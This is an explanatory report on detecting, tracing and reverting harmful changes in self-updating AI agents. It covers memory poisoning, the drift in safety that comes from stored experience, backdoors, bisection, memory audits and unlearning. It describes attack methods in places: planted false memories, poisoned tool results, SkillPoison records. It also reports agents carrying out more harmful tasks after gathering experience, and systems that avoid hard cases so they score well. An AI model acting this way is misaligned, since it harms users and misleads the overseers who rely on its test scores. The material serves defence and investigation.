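Pulipaka and colleagues measured the steps separately because otherwise a model that rarely stores false memories would leave too few cases to study the later steps. For the first step, they prepared 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory. They counted a success only if the model stored a memory with the same meaning as the intended one. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of the false memories and Kimi-K2.6 up to 95%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 that were meant to influence an agent's actions.

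The researchers then opened new sessions without the original document. In setups where a separate memory manager handled retrieval, the whole process, from writing the memory to using it, succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of tests of conversational behaviour. It succeeded in up to 66% of tests where an agent worked on a task close to the memory's subject. The preprint is inconsistent about another prominent figure, 60% to 89%. In the abstract, it is the share of retrieved memories that led to the intended action, but in the introduction, it is the share of memories that the system retrieved.

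The researchers chose later conversations in which the memory could matter, so these rates don't measure how often a poisoned memory does harm in ordinary use. To estimate that, the retailer would have to multiply each rate by how often the subject comes up. If a memory is relevant to one request in 10,000, and the assistant retrieves and acts on it in half of those cases, it does harm in one request in 20,000. The waiting times for the travel kettle apply to that memory too.

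*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed the effects over more sessions. Its agents did ordinary tasks in areas such as banking and travel, read one poisoned tool result along the way, and then continued without further interference. The benchmark contains 155 such series of sessions, some starting with a long history of unrelated conversations, so that the poisoned item is only one of many the memory system could retrieve. All five memory systems tested were susceptible, although the later effects varied substantially between them. Adapting the poisoned text to a particular memory system raised the attack's success rate by roughly 2% to 31%, so a test with one standard text can underestimate the risk.

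A dormant memory can also multiply once it becomes active. Yang and colleagues distinguish *persistence*, in which the agent retrieves the original poisoned entry, from *propagation*, in which the instruction has reached other entries. An agent might retrieve the instruction, carry it out and save a session record that repeats it. If nobody notices the first harmful action, the system may hold several copies of the instruction by the time the second occurs.

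How serious this looks depends on the measure. If an agent follows the planted instruction in one of ten later sessions, Yang and colleagues' measure of *behavioural reach* counts the whole series as affected, while their task-level measure counts only one session in ten. The retailer would want both figures, because the first shows whether the poison ever works and the second is closer to the number of wrong refunds.

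Some of the defences Pulipaka and colleagues tried reduced the number of false memories that models stored, but they were unreliable across models and against attackers who adapted. The design of the memory system can also limit a defence. If a separate process writes the memories some time after a conversation, the false material is already in the record before that process runs.

### Harm that needs a second update

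Suppose on day 3 the retailer allows the assistant to pay a refund to a different card if the customer asks, which is safe because the assistant checks the customer's identity first. On day 8, a new skill skips the identity check for orders under $50, which would be reasonable if refunds could only go back to the original card. Each update passes its own tests, but together they let anyone with the order number for a purchase under $50 collect someone else's refund.

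No test on day 3 could have revealed this, because the second update didn't exist yet. The day-8 tests could have, since the copy under test already contained the first update, but they would naturally focus on small orders and processing speed, and testers would have had no obvious reason to ask for payment to another card.

The retailer could catch such cases by keeping the test questions from each update and asking them again after later ones. If the day-3 questions had included a stranger who wants a refund on his own card, the assistant would have failed that question on day 8. Because the current system contains every update, after thirty updates the retailer needs to run only thirty sets of questions, rather than test each of the 435 possible pairs of updates separately.

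Stored records can also become harmful in combination. Yang and colleagues cite a benchmark called MemPoison, in which filters admitted records that became harmful only when the agent retrieved them together or when a later trigger arrived. A filter that examines one record at a time cannot detect harm that depends on several records.

The second change can also happen outside the system. *OpenART* (2026), a study of agents in changing environments, describes cases in which an agent's plan stays the same but a file it refers to changes, making a previously valid step unsafe. In other cases, an agent checks risky content once but not when equivalent content reappears in a place the agent trusts. For the retailer, this could happen if the assistant saved a skill that told it to follow the instructions on a supplier's web page, and the supplier later changed the page.

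The second update can also be a routine round of training. In *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*, Shin and Park (2024) showed that a backdoor in an image classifier can stay inactive until someone fine-tunes the model on clean data. Testing the model before that fine-tuning would not reveal the backdoor, even with the right trigger.

### Many acceptable changes

The goodwill refund that slowly became shop policy was an invented example of harmless experience leading to bad behaviour. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether this happens in practice. They let agents gather experience from harmless web and household tasks, stored the lessons as text, and then gave the agents harmful tasks. The weights of the seven underlying models never changed. At each step, an agent retrieved the three most relevant stored items.

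After gathering experience, all seven models carried out more of the harmful tasks on all three benchmarks. The increases were 6 to 14 percentage points on BrowserART (harmful tasks in a web browser), about 2 to 7 points on the web part of Agent-SafetyBench, and about 3 to 12 points on household tasks in SafeAgentBench. The agents had become less likely to refuse even though none of their experience came from a harmful request.

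Longer prompts can change a model's behaviour by themselves, so the researchers ran a control that replaced the retrieved experience with extra system instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful BrowserART tasks that each model carried out. In these runs, the agents kept adding experience as they worked.

| Model | Before | With experience | With extra instructions instead |
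|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The extra text alone had little effect, which suggests that the content of the experience was responsible. The scores are all whole percentages, so the benchmark probably has only about 100 tasks, and Claude's five-point rise could be due to chance. The agreement between models is stronger evidence than any single result.

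Zhao and colleagues also read the cases in which an agent had switched from a safe response to an unsafe one. For GPT-4o on BrowserART, they attributed half of the switches to general step-by-step procedures and another 45% to experience that was harmless where the agent acquired it but unsafe in a sensitive setting. The stored notes described how to finish a task but contained little about when to decline one. When they had GPT-4o retrieve more of these notes at once, it behaved unsafely more often, although each note was harmless.

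In the household tests, which measured safety every 20 steps, the share of harmful tasks that the models carried out rose sharply at first and then stayed high. No model returned to its starting level, and safety declined further in runs of about 800 steps. An operator who expects slow drift and waits a month to run the first check could therefore miss most of the change.

The obvious remedy is to store refusals too. In a test with 50 harmful tasks mixed into the experience, remembered refusals held down the rate of unsafe actions, but the agents completed fewer harmless tasks. The retailer could end up with an assistant that turns down legitimate refunds because it remembers refusing fraudulent ones. All these results come from simulated benchmarks with an automatic grader, so the size of the effect in a real product is unknown.

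An attacker could also exploit the tendency to generalize from success. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) used only records of tasks that an agent had completed correctly, and every record passed verification. The skills that agents derived from these records still applied a useful behaviour in situations where it did harm, with a reported success rate of 95.71%. The attack relies on the strong assumption that the attacker can choose which records the agent learns from and attach explanations to them. Two earlier methods put the harmful behaviour directly into the records. The agents' own checks rejected 24 of 36 such attempts, and only three produced the complete behaviour. Checking each record therefore offers some protection against openly bad material, but the operator also has to test the finished skill outside the situations it came from.

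### Repeating the same probes

To detect gradual change, an operator can run a fixed probe set after every update and compare the answers with those of an early version. This kind of measurement is fairly new for agents. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) found no benchmark that tracked safety over a long period of self-directed change.

Chen and colleagues propose a measure called Boundary Drift:

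$$BD_t = d\big(b(A_0),\, b(A_t)\big).$$

Here $b(A_t)$ is the list of the system's decisions at step $t$ on a fixed set of paired safety probes, and $d$ is a distance measure the operator chooses in advance. The simplest choice is the share of probes on which the decision has changed since $A_0$.

The retailer could write 100 pairs of similar refund requests, with one request in each pair that the assistant should grant and one that it should decline. Suppose the original assistant gets 180 of the 200 right, and on day 20 it decides 12 of them differently. Boundary Drift is then 12/200, or 0.06, whether the 12 changes corrected earlier mistakes or made the assistant pay refunds that it used to decline correctly. To find out whether the assistant has improved or become worse, the retailer has to check the labels on the changed requests. The retailer could also use the labels to tell whether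 the assistant pays too readily or refuses too readily, which is the trade-off that Zhao and colleagues found.

The baseline should date from before the assistant starts to accumulate experience. Otherwise, it may already include the early rise in unsafe behaviour. The retailer should also run the probes twice on the unchanged system to see how much its answers vary without an update. Chen and colleagues recommend tracking versions of the evaluator as well as the agent. If a program classifies the assistant's replies, replacing that program can change the score even though the assistant stays the same.

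To test stored memories, the retailer should run each probe in a new session on a copy of the live system with its full memory, so that dormant items can be retrieved. It should discard the copy afterwards, or the assistant may save the probes as memories and learn from the test.

Repeating a fixed set of probes does little to uncover a rare trigger. If the retailer had drawn the 200 probes at random from its traffic, they would have had a 1% chance of including the travel kettle, and running the same 200 every day for a month would not raise that chance. Drawing 200 new requests each day would raise it to 26% over 30 days. Fixed probes are better at showing changes in the model's behavior because the questions stay the same, so the retailer needs both fixed and new probes.

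A model can also score well by avoiding hard cases. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) points out that a robot that partly chooses its own tasks may score misleadingly well on a fixed benchmark by avoiding situations in which it would probably fail. Cursor's Composer similarly asked questions instead of making risky edits. The retailer's assistant could avoid wrong payments by passing every difficult refund request to a human, so the retailer should record a hand-off as a separate kind of decision and track how often it happens.

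Chen and colleagues present Boundary Drift as a proposed metric, not an established one, so the retailer would have to decide how large a score should trigger an investigation. Results from individual probes may be more useful than the total score. If the model passes a probe on day 19 and fails it on day 20, the retailer knows when the behaviour changed. But the update that introduced the fault may be much older, and finding it takes a separate investigation, which the next section covers.

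## Finding the update that caused the harm

Suppose the forged supplier note was about the travel kettle, and the retailer notices a wrong refund only on day 64, after 64 nightly updates. The note could have arrived on any earlier day. But the retailer has a request that triggers the fault, so it can give that request to older versions of the assistant and see which ones issue the refund.

### Searching through old versions

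*Bisection* finds the first bad version by repeatedly halving the range of suspects. The retailer first confirms that the original assistant, $A_0$, declines the refund and that $A_{64}$ pays it. It then tests $A_{32}$. If that version also pays, the fault entered during the first 32 updates, and if not, during the last 32. If the note arrived on day 10, the search runs like this:

| Version tested | $A_{32}$ | $A_{16}$ | $A_8$ | $A_{12}$ | $A_{10}$ | $A_{11}$ |
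|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the refund? | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

$A_{10}$ declines the refund and $A_{11}$ pays it, so the update on the night of day 10 introduced the fault. Six comparisons are enough to search 64 updates, because $64 = 2^6$, and ten are enough for 1,000. If $A_0$ had also paid the refund, the cause would probably lie outside the updates, for example in a supplier's web page that the assistant consults.

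Bisection assumes that every test result is correct. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, all six are right only $0.95^6$, or about 74%, of the time. A single error sends the search into the wrong half, and later tests can't correct the mistake. For instance, if the retailer wrongly passed $A_{32}$, every later version would fail, and the search would wrongly identify the update that produced $A_{33}$ as the cause. The retailer can catch this by retesting the last good version and the first bad one several times.

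If a fault is intermittent, each version tested in the search needs repeated runs. If a bad version pays the refund in only 20% of runs, a single run will miss the fault 80% of the time. With 21 runs, the chance of missing it falls below 1%, since $0.8^{21} \approx 0.009$. Six comparisons then take up to 126 runs, far fewer than the 1,344 needed to test all 64 updated versions the same way.

A fault can also disappear and return. Suppose a rewritten skill happened to suppress the forged rule from $A_{21}$ to $A_{39}$. The search would find $A_{32}$ good and $A_{48}$ bad, so it would end at $A_{40}$. The assistant's behaviour did get worse that night, but the rule had been in the system for a month.

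Bisection is also misleading when two updates together cause a fault. In the earlier example, the assistant gained permission on day 3 to refund a different card, and on day 8 it stopped checking identity for small orders. Bisection would identify only the day-8 update. Reverting that update would stop the harm, but any later update that relaxed the identity check could bring the harm back.

### Removing one item at a time

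The update on the night of day 10 may have changed hundreds of memories, several skills and the adapter. The retailer can delete one item from a copy of the system and run the request again. If the assistant now declines the refund, the harm depended on that item. This test, called *counterfactual removal*, works well when a single item is responsible, but it can fail in two ways when the harm involves two items.

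| Items present | Harm if both are needed | Harm if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | yes | yes |
| A only | no | yes |
| B only | no | yes |
| Neither | no | no |

The two changes to the card refunds fit the middle column. Removing either one stops the harm, so both appear to be the cause, and the retailer has to decide from its own policy which was the mistake. The kettle rule fits the last column because the tidying process copied it into both a summary and the refund skill. Deleting only one of these copies doesn't stop the harm, so neither appears to be the cause.

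The retailer can tell these cases apart by also removing all the suspects and putting each one back on its own. The harm returns with each item if either is enough to cause it, but with neither if both are needed. For 20 suspects, the two passes take about 40 reruns, whereas testing every combination would take more than a million. The two passes can still miss more complicated causes, such as an item that does harm only alongside one of two others.

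*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) automates the removal test for agents' memories. For each harmful event, the program removes one retrieved memory, reruns the agent and records how much the harm falls. It then adds up each memory's reductions across all the events. This score can miss memories that support one another, so MemAudit adds a second score for how strongly a memory contradicts others on similar subjects. The operator deletes the memories with the highest combined scores.

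The MemAudit paper reports tests against MINJA, an attack that plants records through ordinary conversations. In one task, the planted records made an agent answer questions wrongly, and in the other, they made a shopping agent buy a particular product. The table shows how often the attack succeeded against GPT-4o.

| | Questions (20% of memories poisoned) | Shopping (15% poisoned) |
|---|---|---|
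| Before the clean-up | 70% | 83.3% |
| After deleting as many memories at random | 74% | 87.3% |
| Using only the contradiction score | 46% | 47.2% |
| Using only the removal score | 32% | 48.3% |
| Using both scores | 0% | 0% |

The attack's success rate also fell to zero on GPT-4o mini in both tasks and on DeepSeek in the shopping task. For DeepSeek on the questions, the preprint gives 10% in one table and 0% in another. The results depended heavily on the weight given to the removal score. With GPT-4o on the questions, a weight of 0.6 reduced the rate to zero, but 0.4 left it at 34% and 0.8 at 29%. An operator would probably have to try several weights and rerun the known failures after each.

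MemAudit did not reliably stop the attack when about a quarter of the stored memories were poisoned. In the question task, with 25% poisoned, the attack still succeeded 40% to 70% of the time after the clean-up, depending on the model. In the shopping task, with 24% poisoned, it succeeded 80% to 87% of the time. The preprint lists the same success rate before the clean-up for every percentage of poisoned memories, even zero, so it is unclear how much the deletions helped in these cases.

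Tan and colleagues' explanation of the failure is much like the case in the last column of the truth table. When the agent loses one poisoned memory, others still support the same behaviour. The contradiction score also fails, because the poisoned memories agree with each other and no longer stand out. When poisoned memories make up this much of the store, Tan and colleagues suggest rolling back or cleaning up the whole store.

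### Mistaking a memory fault for a model fault

An investigator can also look for the harmful update in the wrong store. If the retailer assumes that the adapter caused the refunds and retrains it, the forged memory stays in place and the refunds continue. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) call this mistake the *Misattribution Gap*. They studied three agents that shared a memory and wrote business and medical reports. A planted document that looked like company policy led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that the rules prohibited.

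The researchers took 64 cases in which the document had caused harm and applied three existing methods for finding the cause of a failure from an agent's logs. A binary search through the log attributed all 64 failures to the model. The second method correctly attributed 32 to the memory, and the third classified every case as ambiguous. The abstract presents the binary search result as the overall result.

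Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that auditing the model alone can't distinguish a poisoned memory from a badly trained model. The proof assumes that nothing in the logs marks the planted document as unusual, and it doesn't apply to an investigator who can change the memory and rerun the system. The retailer could run the weights of $A_{64}$ with the memories and skills of $A_{10}$, then the weights of $A_{10}$ with the memories and skills of $A_{64}$. If only the second combination pays the refund, the fault is in the memories or skills. If both pay it, the weights can cause the harm on their own, and so can the memories and skills. This is likely once the adapter has trained on weeks of wrong refunds.

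*Counterfactual Composition Testing* is a proposed method for finding the document itself. It first runs the system three times to confirm that the harm recurs. It then removes stored documents one at a time, starting with those the agents retrieve most often, and runs the system three times after each removal. It identifies the cause as the first document whose removal stops the harm in most runs. Testing a store of 91 documents could take 276 runs, although a document that does a lot of harm will usually be tested early.

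The method identified the planted document in 21 of 25 attack scenarios. In one of the other four, the harm didn't recur, so Ahad and colleagues exclude it and report 21 of 24, or 87.5%. In the remaining three, the model kept writing patient identifiers after they removed the document, apparently because the clinical vocabulary in the stored reports was enough for it to infer them.

The method raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios, but with so few tests, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is about 19%. The published figures come from the last of six runs, and the researchers added repetitions and replaced a troublesome test document between runs. In the earlier runs, the method found the cause in 76% to 84% of all 25 scenarios, and two of those runs produced a false alarm. Each attack used a single planted document, which suits a method that removes one entry at a time.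 Ahad and colleagues acknowledge that finding several documents that work together could require searching through combinations.

### What tool-call logs reveal

Before removing anything, the retailer can check what the assistant retrieved before it paid. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) tested how much a log of an agent's tool calls reveals about such an attack. In the experiments, a poisoned memory contained an instruction to send information to an outsider. When the agent could reach its memory only through a logged tool, a retrieval came before the forbidden action in all 289 successful attacks.

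This is almost logically necessary, since the agent had to look up the outsider's address before using it. The 289 successes also came from only 87 distinct scenarios, and none of the preregistered comparisons was large enough to rule out an exception rate of 10%.

The pattern is poor evidence of an attack, however, because agents also consult their memory before sending legitimate messages. Across 13 models and 4,160 runs, 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless sessions showed the same pattern. If 1% of sessions were attacks, fewer than 4% of flagged sessions would be attacks. Leong recommended the pattern as a first filter in an earlier version of the preprint but withdrew the recommendation in this one. An investigator can still use the log to list memories to test by removal.

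That list may be incomplete, because many systems insert relevant memories into the model's prompt automatically, without a tool call. In one comparison using GPT-4.1, the retrieval appeared in the log for all 80 successful attacks that used a memory tool, but for none of the 141 in which the surrounding software supplied the memory. A memory could therefore still have caused the harm even if the log shows no memory calls. Recording automatic retrieval as its own event solves this problem, and Leong notes that standard monitoring tools already support it.

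### Tracing behaviour to training data

An investigator can't delete one lesson from a model's weights as easily as a line of text. The direct test is to retrain without a suspect example, but this is too expensive to repeat for thousands of examples. *Training-data attribution* estimates what the retraining would show. One common method is TracIn, which *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) describes as a sum over the training steps that used an example $z$:

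$$\text{TracIn}(z) = \sum_{j:\, z \in B_j} \eta_j\, \nabla f(\theta_j) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_j, z).$$

At step $j$, $B_j$ is the batch of examples, $\eta_j$ is the step size and $\theta_j$ is the model's weights. The training loss is $\ell$. To trace a wrong refund, $f$ could be the model's loss on the reply that granted it, which falls as the reply becomes more likely. The product of the two gradients estimates how much a training step on $z$ changed $f$. A high positive score means the example made the wrong reply more likely.

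Estimates of how a model would change without certain training examples have often been unreliable for large networks. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) tests a more exact method by removing a random 1% of the training data, retraining, and comparing the predicted losses with the real ones. The correlation was 0.96 for a small image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For a two-billion-parameter language model it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. This accuracy depends on fixing the starting weights and the order of the data. Otherwise, two runs on the same data can produce different models, and no method can attribute that difference to a training example.

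Even a good ranking may not lead to an effective repair. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which it gave harmful answers to about 45% of a set of broader questions. They ranked the examples by estimated influence and retrained 12 times for each test. Removing the top 20% lowered the rate only to about 40%. Removing a random 20% had almost no effect, so the ranking did contain real information. But the model was still learning from the remaining 4,720 examples, and just 5% of the original set, about 295 examples, was enough to produce roughly the full effect.

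Attribution worked better when the bad examples were a minority. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) investigated why OLMo 2, an open language model, sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit. They compared the model's internal activity during the bad replies with the activity that each of 378,341 training examples encouraged. Retraining without the 30,000 most similar examples reduced harmful replies by 63%, and retraining with the preferences in those examples reversed reduced them by 78%. This was possible only because OLMo's developers had published the training data and the earlier checkpoint.

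These retraining tests used fixed datasets. In a continual system, an example's effect also depends on when the model sees it. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith et al., 2025) showed this in a small network that learned to classify living things. An example of a dog helped the network learn about sparrows while it was learning to separate animals from plants, but hindered that learning later, when it was separating mammals from birds. Retraining without the example confirmed the reversal. The retailer should therefore trace a fault to both an example and the night the model trained on it, since the same text could have had a different effect a month earlier.

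The assistant also influences the conversations it will learn from next. *RL-IF* (2026) notes that most attribution methods assume a fixed source of data and ignore this effect. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) shows that there are two ways to define an example's effect. An investigator can leave out the example and keep all the later data, or leave it out and let the system collect new data. The two results can have opposite signs.

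Suppose a retailer's assistant wrongly grants 10% of refund requests. A bad training example raises this rate by five percentage points, and the resulting complaints lead to a correction that lowers it by eight, so the rate ends at 7%. If the retailer deletes the example but keeps the complaints in the training data, the rate becomes 2%, and the example appears to have added five points. But without the example there would have been no complaints and no correction, and the rate would have stayed at 10%, so the example's overall effect was to lower the rate by three points.

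Rege proves that, in general, an operator cannot answer the second question by rerunning the existing log. An exception is when the system influences its later data only through its choice of actions, the operator knows how likely each action was, and the original system had some chance of taking every action the changed one might take. The work is theoretical, and a live assistant would rarely meet these conditions.

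Attackers may also try to manipulate attribution scores. Research on attribution seldom considers this possibility, according to *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026). A low score is therefore weak evidence that an example from an untrusted source is harmless.

### Records to keep before anything goes wrong

Each of these methods relies on records that the operator can't reliably recreate later.

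| Method | What the operator must have saved |
|---|---|
| Bisection | A full snapshot after each update, including weights, memories, skills and workflow rules |
| Removing stored items | The request, the exact text of every retrieved item and a copy of the store at that time |
| Reading tool-call logs | Every tool call, plus automatic retrievals as separate events |
| Training-data attribution | The training data and its order, starting weights, random seeds, step sizes and intermediate checkpoints |
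| Estimating the effect on later data | The probability of each action the assistant could have taken |

If the retailer keeps only one snapshot a week, bisection can narrow the search only to a span of seven nights. If the logs lack the retrieved memories, an investigator can repeat the retrieval on a saved copy of the memory store, as Tan and colleagues did for the shopping agent. The current memory store could return different memories.

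The retailer also needs a safe way to rerun old cases, or each test could issue another refund. It can replace the payment system and other tools with recorded responses, but those recordings cover only what the assistant did the first time. If the assistant asks for an order number it didn't request before, the retailer has to simulate the customer's answer.

Finally, the records have to last longer than the fault stays hidden. If the retailer catches only one wrong travel-kettle refund in five and deletes its logs and snapshots after 30 days, it will more likely than not have deleted those from the night of the forged note before it discovers the fault.

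## Reverting parameters and edited facts

The retailer has found by bisection that the update on the night of day 10 introduced the false rule about travel kettles. Deleting the forged note won't remove what the adapter learned from it, but the retailer can repair the weights in five ways.

| Procedure | What it restores | What it loses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading an old snapshot | The exact earlier state | Every later update, good or bad | Storage |
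| Loading a snapshot and replaying the later data without the bad source | The state that the remaining data would have produced | Little, if the log is complete | Repeating all the later training |
| Detaching an adapter | The model without the adapter | Everything else the adapter learned | Almost none |
| Reversing a fact edit | Often the old answer | Sometimes other edits too | Low |
| Approximate unlearning (training meant to remove an effect) | No particular earlier state | Possibly some unrelated abilities | A short training run and a lot of testing |

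### Why subtraction does not undo an update

The retailer could instead try to subtract the change that the bad update made. It has saved both $A_{10}$ and $A_{11}$, so it could compute the difference between their weights and subtract it from the weights of $A_{64}$.

A model with a single weight, θ, shows why this fails. Each update moves θ halfway to a target set by the new data. θ starts at 0, then receives a bad update with a target of 10, followed by a good update with a target of 2.

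| | After the bad update | After the good update |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 5 | 3.5 |
| Without the bad update | – | 1 |
| After subtracting the bad update's +5 | – | −1.5 |

Subtracting the bad update gives θ = −1.5, but the correct value is 1. The good update lowered θ from 5 to 3.5, whereas without the bad update it would have raised θ from 0 to 1. The bad update's remaining effect was therefore 2.5, so subtracting the original 5 removed twice as much as it should have.

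The error grows with each later update. After $n$ of them, the bad update's remaining effect is $5/2^n$. After ten, that is about 0.005, so subtracting 5 would leave an error of almost 5 in the opposite direction.

Replaying the recorded changes without the bad one doesn't help either. The good update's recorded change to θ would be −1.5, and adding that to the starting value of 0 gives the same wrong result. A correct replay has to recompute each change from the data.

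In this example the retailer could subtract 2.5 instead, because a simple rule fixes the size of every step. This doesn't work for a neural network. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) points out that no efficient function measures how one added example changed the weights, and concludes that an operator can return to an earlier model only if it was saved. Attribution methods have since improved, but the method of Ilyas and Engstrom predicts how a model's losses would change and doesn't produce the repaired weights.

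### What a snapshot has to contain

Developers can remove a fault without understanding it by loading a snapshot from before the fault was introduced. OpenAI repaired GPT-4o this way in April 2025. In the one-weight example, loading the snapshot restores θ to 0, which removes both the bad update and the good one.

If the model is going to keep learning, the retailer has to restore the weights and everything else that affects the next update or answer.

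| Item | What can go wrong if the retailer restores only the weights |
|---|---|
| Optimizer state | Averages of recent gradients keep pushing the weights towards the bad data |
| Rehearsal buffer | Bad examples return to the training data |
| Adapters | The product attaches an adapter to a base model it was not trained with |
| Caches | The product reuses answers or partial computations from the bad version |
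| Data order | Training repeats some examples and skips others |
| Random seeds | A replay makes different random choices, so nobody can check it exactly |

The optimizer state is easy to overlook when restoring a model. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares. With the common settings, a bad gradient's contribution to the first average is still 35% of its original size after ten steps ($0.9^{10}$), and its contribution to the second is still 37% after 1,000 steps ($0.999^{1000}$). A model restored with the wrong averages would therefore resume learning in a different direction. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) counts a restoration as exact only if both the weights and the optimizer state match.

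In X's largest test, a complete snapshot of a 2.8-billion-parameter model, including its optimizer state, took up 11.1 GB. Saving one every night for 64 nights would take about 710 GB. The retailer trains only an adapter, so its nightly snapshots would be much smaller.

### Replaying the later data

To keep the good updates, the retailer can load $A_{10}$ and repeat the later training without the forged note. In the one-weight example, this gives the right answer, 1.

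The operator has to prepare for a rollback before the fault occurs. X's system writes a 32-byte record for each small batch of training examples, containing the random seed, the learning rate, the step number and a checksum. A separate list gives the examples in order. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the records and the list took up about 4.1 MB, or 0.037% of the size of one checkpoint.

The operator also has to decide what "training without the bad data" means. If a batch of four examples loses one and the training averages over the batch, each remaining example counts for a third instead of a quarter. If later examples move up to fill the gap, every later batch changes. X avoids both problems by summing the losses instead of averaging them and filling the empty place with a dummy example of zero weight. On a model with 160 million parameters, dropping the examples or repacking the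 batches led to different weights in all four deletion tests. Both alternatives are also acceptable, but an operator has to choose a definition in advance to be able to tell whether a replay was exact.

With the dummy examples, replay was exact in every test on three models. For the largest model, all 2,775,208,960 values and the optimizer state matched those of a separate reference run. The two runs shared much of their code, so a bug in that code could have affected both. Each test ran on a single graphics processor and handled one deletion request. Large models train on many processors at once, which makes the order of operations harder to reproduce.

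Replay saved almost no time when the bad examples were scattered. Removing a random 5% of the data from the largest model took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training. If $m$ bad examples fall at random points in a training run, they divide it into $m+1$ stretches of equal average length, and the replay can skip only the first. The expected share to repeat is therefore about

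$$\frac{m}{m+1}.$$

Removing one bad example means repeating half of the run on average, and removing 20 means repeating 95%. The replay is shorter when the bad examples come late. In one test on the smallest model, all the removed examples came late in the run, and the replay took only 41% of the steps.

The retailer can skip the ten updates before the forged note but has to repeat 54. If each takes an hour, the replay takes more than two days. During that time, the retailer must either run an older version of the live assistant or stop it from paying refunds for travel kettles.

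The retailer also has to examine the later data. If it replays the training and leaves out only the note, the model will still be trained on any conversations in which the assistant wrongly refunded a travel kettle. The retailer can remove these conversations or correct the replies, but it still won't get the assistant it would have had if the note had never arrived. Rege's distinction between keeping the later data and collecting it again also applies here.

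Recovering the exact weights through a replay also doesn't guarantee that the model's behaviour will change. X removed 400 of 4,000 examples about fictitious authors from a Llama model's training data and replayed the training exactly, but the model's scores on questions about the removed authors hardly changed. X had not measured the model before the original training, so it is unclear whether that training had taught it those facts. The retailer should therefore rerun its failing refund request after the replay.

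### Limiting how far an example can spread

Replay is slow because one set of weights is trained on all the data. SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, introduced by Bourtoule and colleagues in 2021, divides the data into *shards* and trains a separate model on each. The deployed system combines the models' answers, for instance by majority vote. Each example can influence only one model, so removing it means retraining only that model. The operator also introduces each shard's data in *slices* and saves the weights before each new slice, so retraining can start from the weights saved before the slice containing the bad example.

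The tests divided the training data into 20 shards of 50 slices each. Removing eight examples from a dataset of purchases was 4.63 times as fast as retraining from scratch, and removing 18 from a set of house-number images was 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a harder image-recognition task, removing 39 examples was only 1.36 times as fast, and top-five accuracy (how often the right label was among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19.45 points. Each model had seen only a twentieth of the data. Starting from pretrained models reduced the accuracy loss on complex tasks to about two points.

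Scattered examples cause trouble here too. If $k$ bad examples fall at random into $S$ shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is

$$S\left[1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{S}\right)^k\right].$$

With 20 shards, removing eight examples affects about seven shards, and removing 60 affects about 19. This fits the finding that sharding saved time only while the number of removals was less than three times the number of shards.

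An operator who knows which data is likely to need removal can reduce retraining by keeping that data together. Bourtoule and colleagues tested this for deletion requests from countries with different privacy laws. The retailer could put everything from unverified senders into one shard, preferably in the last slices, so that removing a forged note would require little retraining.

The original SISA design would require the retailer to run 20 language models for every reply. Newer methods keep one base model and partition only the parts that adapt it. X describes three methods from 2025. S3T separates the data across a sequence of small trainable components, and LMEraser gives each partition of private data its own tunable prompt. Muresanu and colleagues replace ordinary fine-tuning with a method based on examples in the prompt, which makes exact deletion efficient.

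Developers can also train a separate model for each update, all from the same starting point, and average their weights. In the one-weight example, the bad update would move one copy from 0 to 5 and the good update would move another from 0 to 1, so the merged weight would be 3. Dropping the bad copy leaves exactly 1, because the good copy never trained on top of the bad one. But *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (2025) notes that merging methods lose accuracy as the number of tasks grows. A retailer with 64 nightly updates would have to merge 64 models, none of which had built on what the others learned.

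Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA for people who want their data erased, and explicitly excluded poisoning from its scope. They argue that their guarantee is much stricter than repairing a poisoned model requires, since the operator mainly wants to recover the lost accuracy. The retailer might accept a repair that takes less computation if the assistant stopped paying the refunds and still handled other requests well.

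### When detaching an adapter is exact

Detaching an adapter exactly restores the earlier model if the base weights stayed fixed and nobody has trained anything on top of the adapter. If a second adapter was trained while the first was active, it still corrects for the first after the first is removed. In the one-weight example, the first adapter could add 5 and the second subtract 1.5. Detaching the first then gives −1.5.

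The retailer updates the same adapter every night, so detaching it would remove all 64 nights of learning. If the retailer instead added a new adapter each night on top of the earlier ones, it could cleanly remove the latest one but not the one from day 10. If it trained each adapter from the same base model, it could remove any of them, but with the same drawback as merging.

Operators sometimes merge an adapter into the base weights to make the model faster. Subtracting the adapter later may not recover the original weights because of rounding. With three significant digits, for example, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and subtracting 0.004 then gives 0.996 instead of 1.00.

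*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses rounding to make updates reversible. Many released models are compressed to four bits, so each weight is one of 16 codes multiplied by a shared scale, and all values within an interval round to the same code. The method moves each weight only within its interval, which changes how the running model behaves, but rounding the weights always gives back the released file. The update is a separate file that the operator can remove by subtraction.

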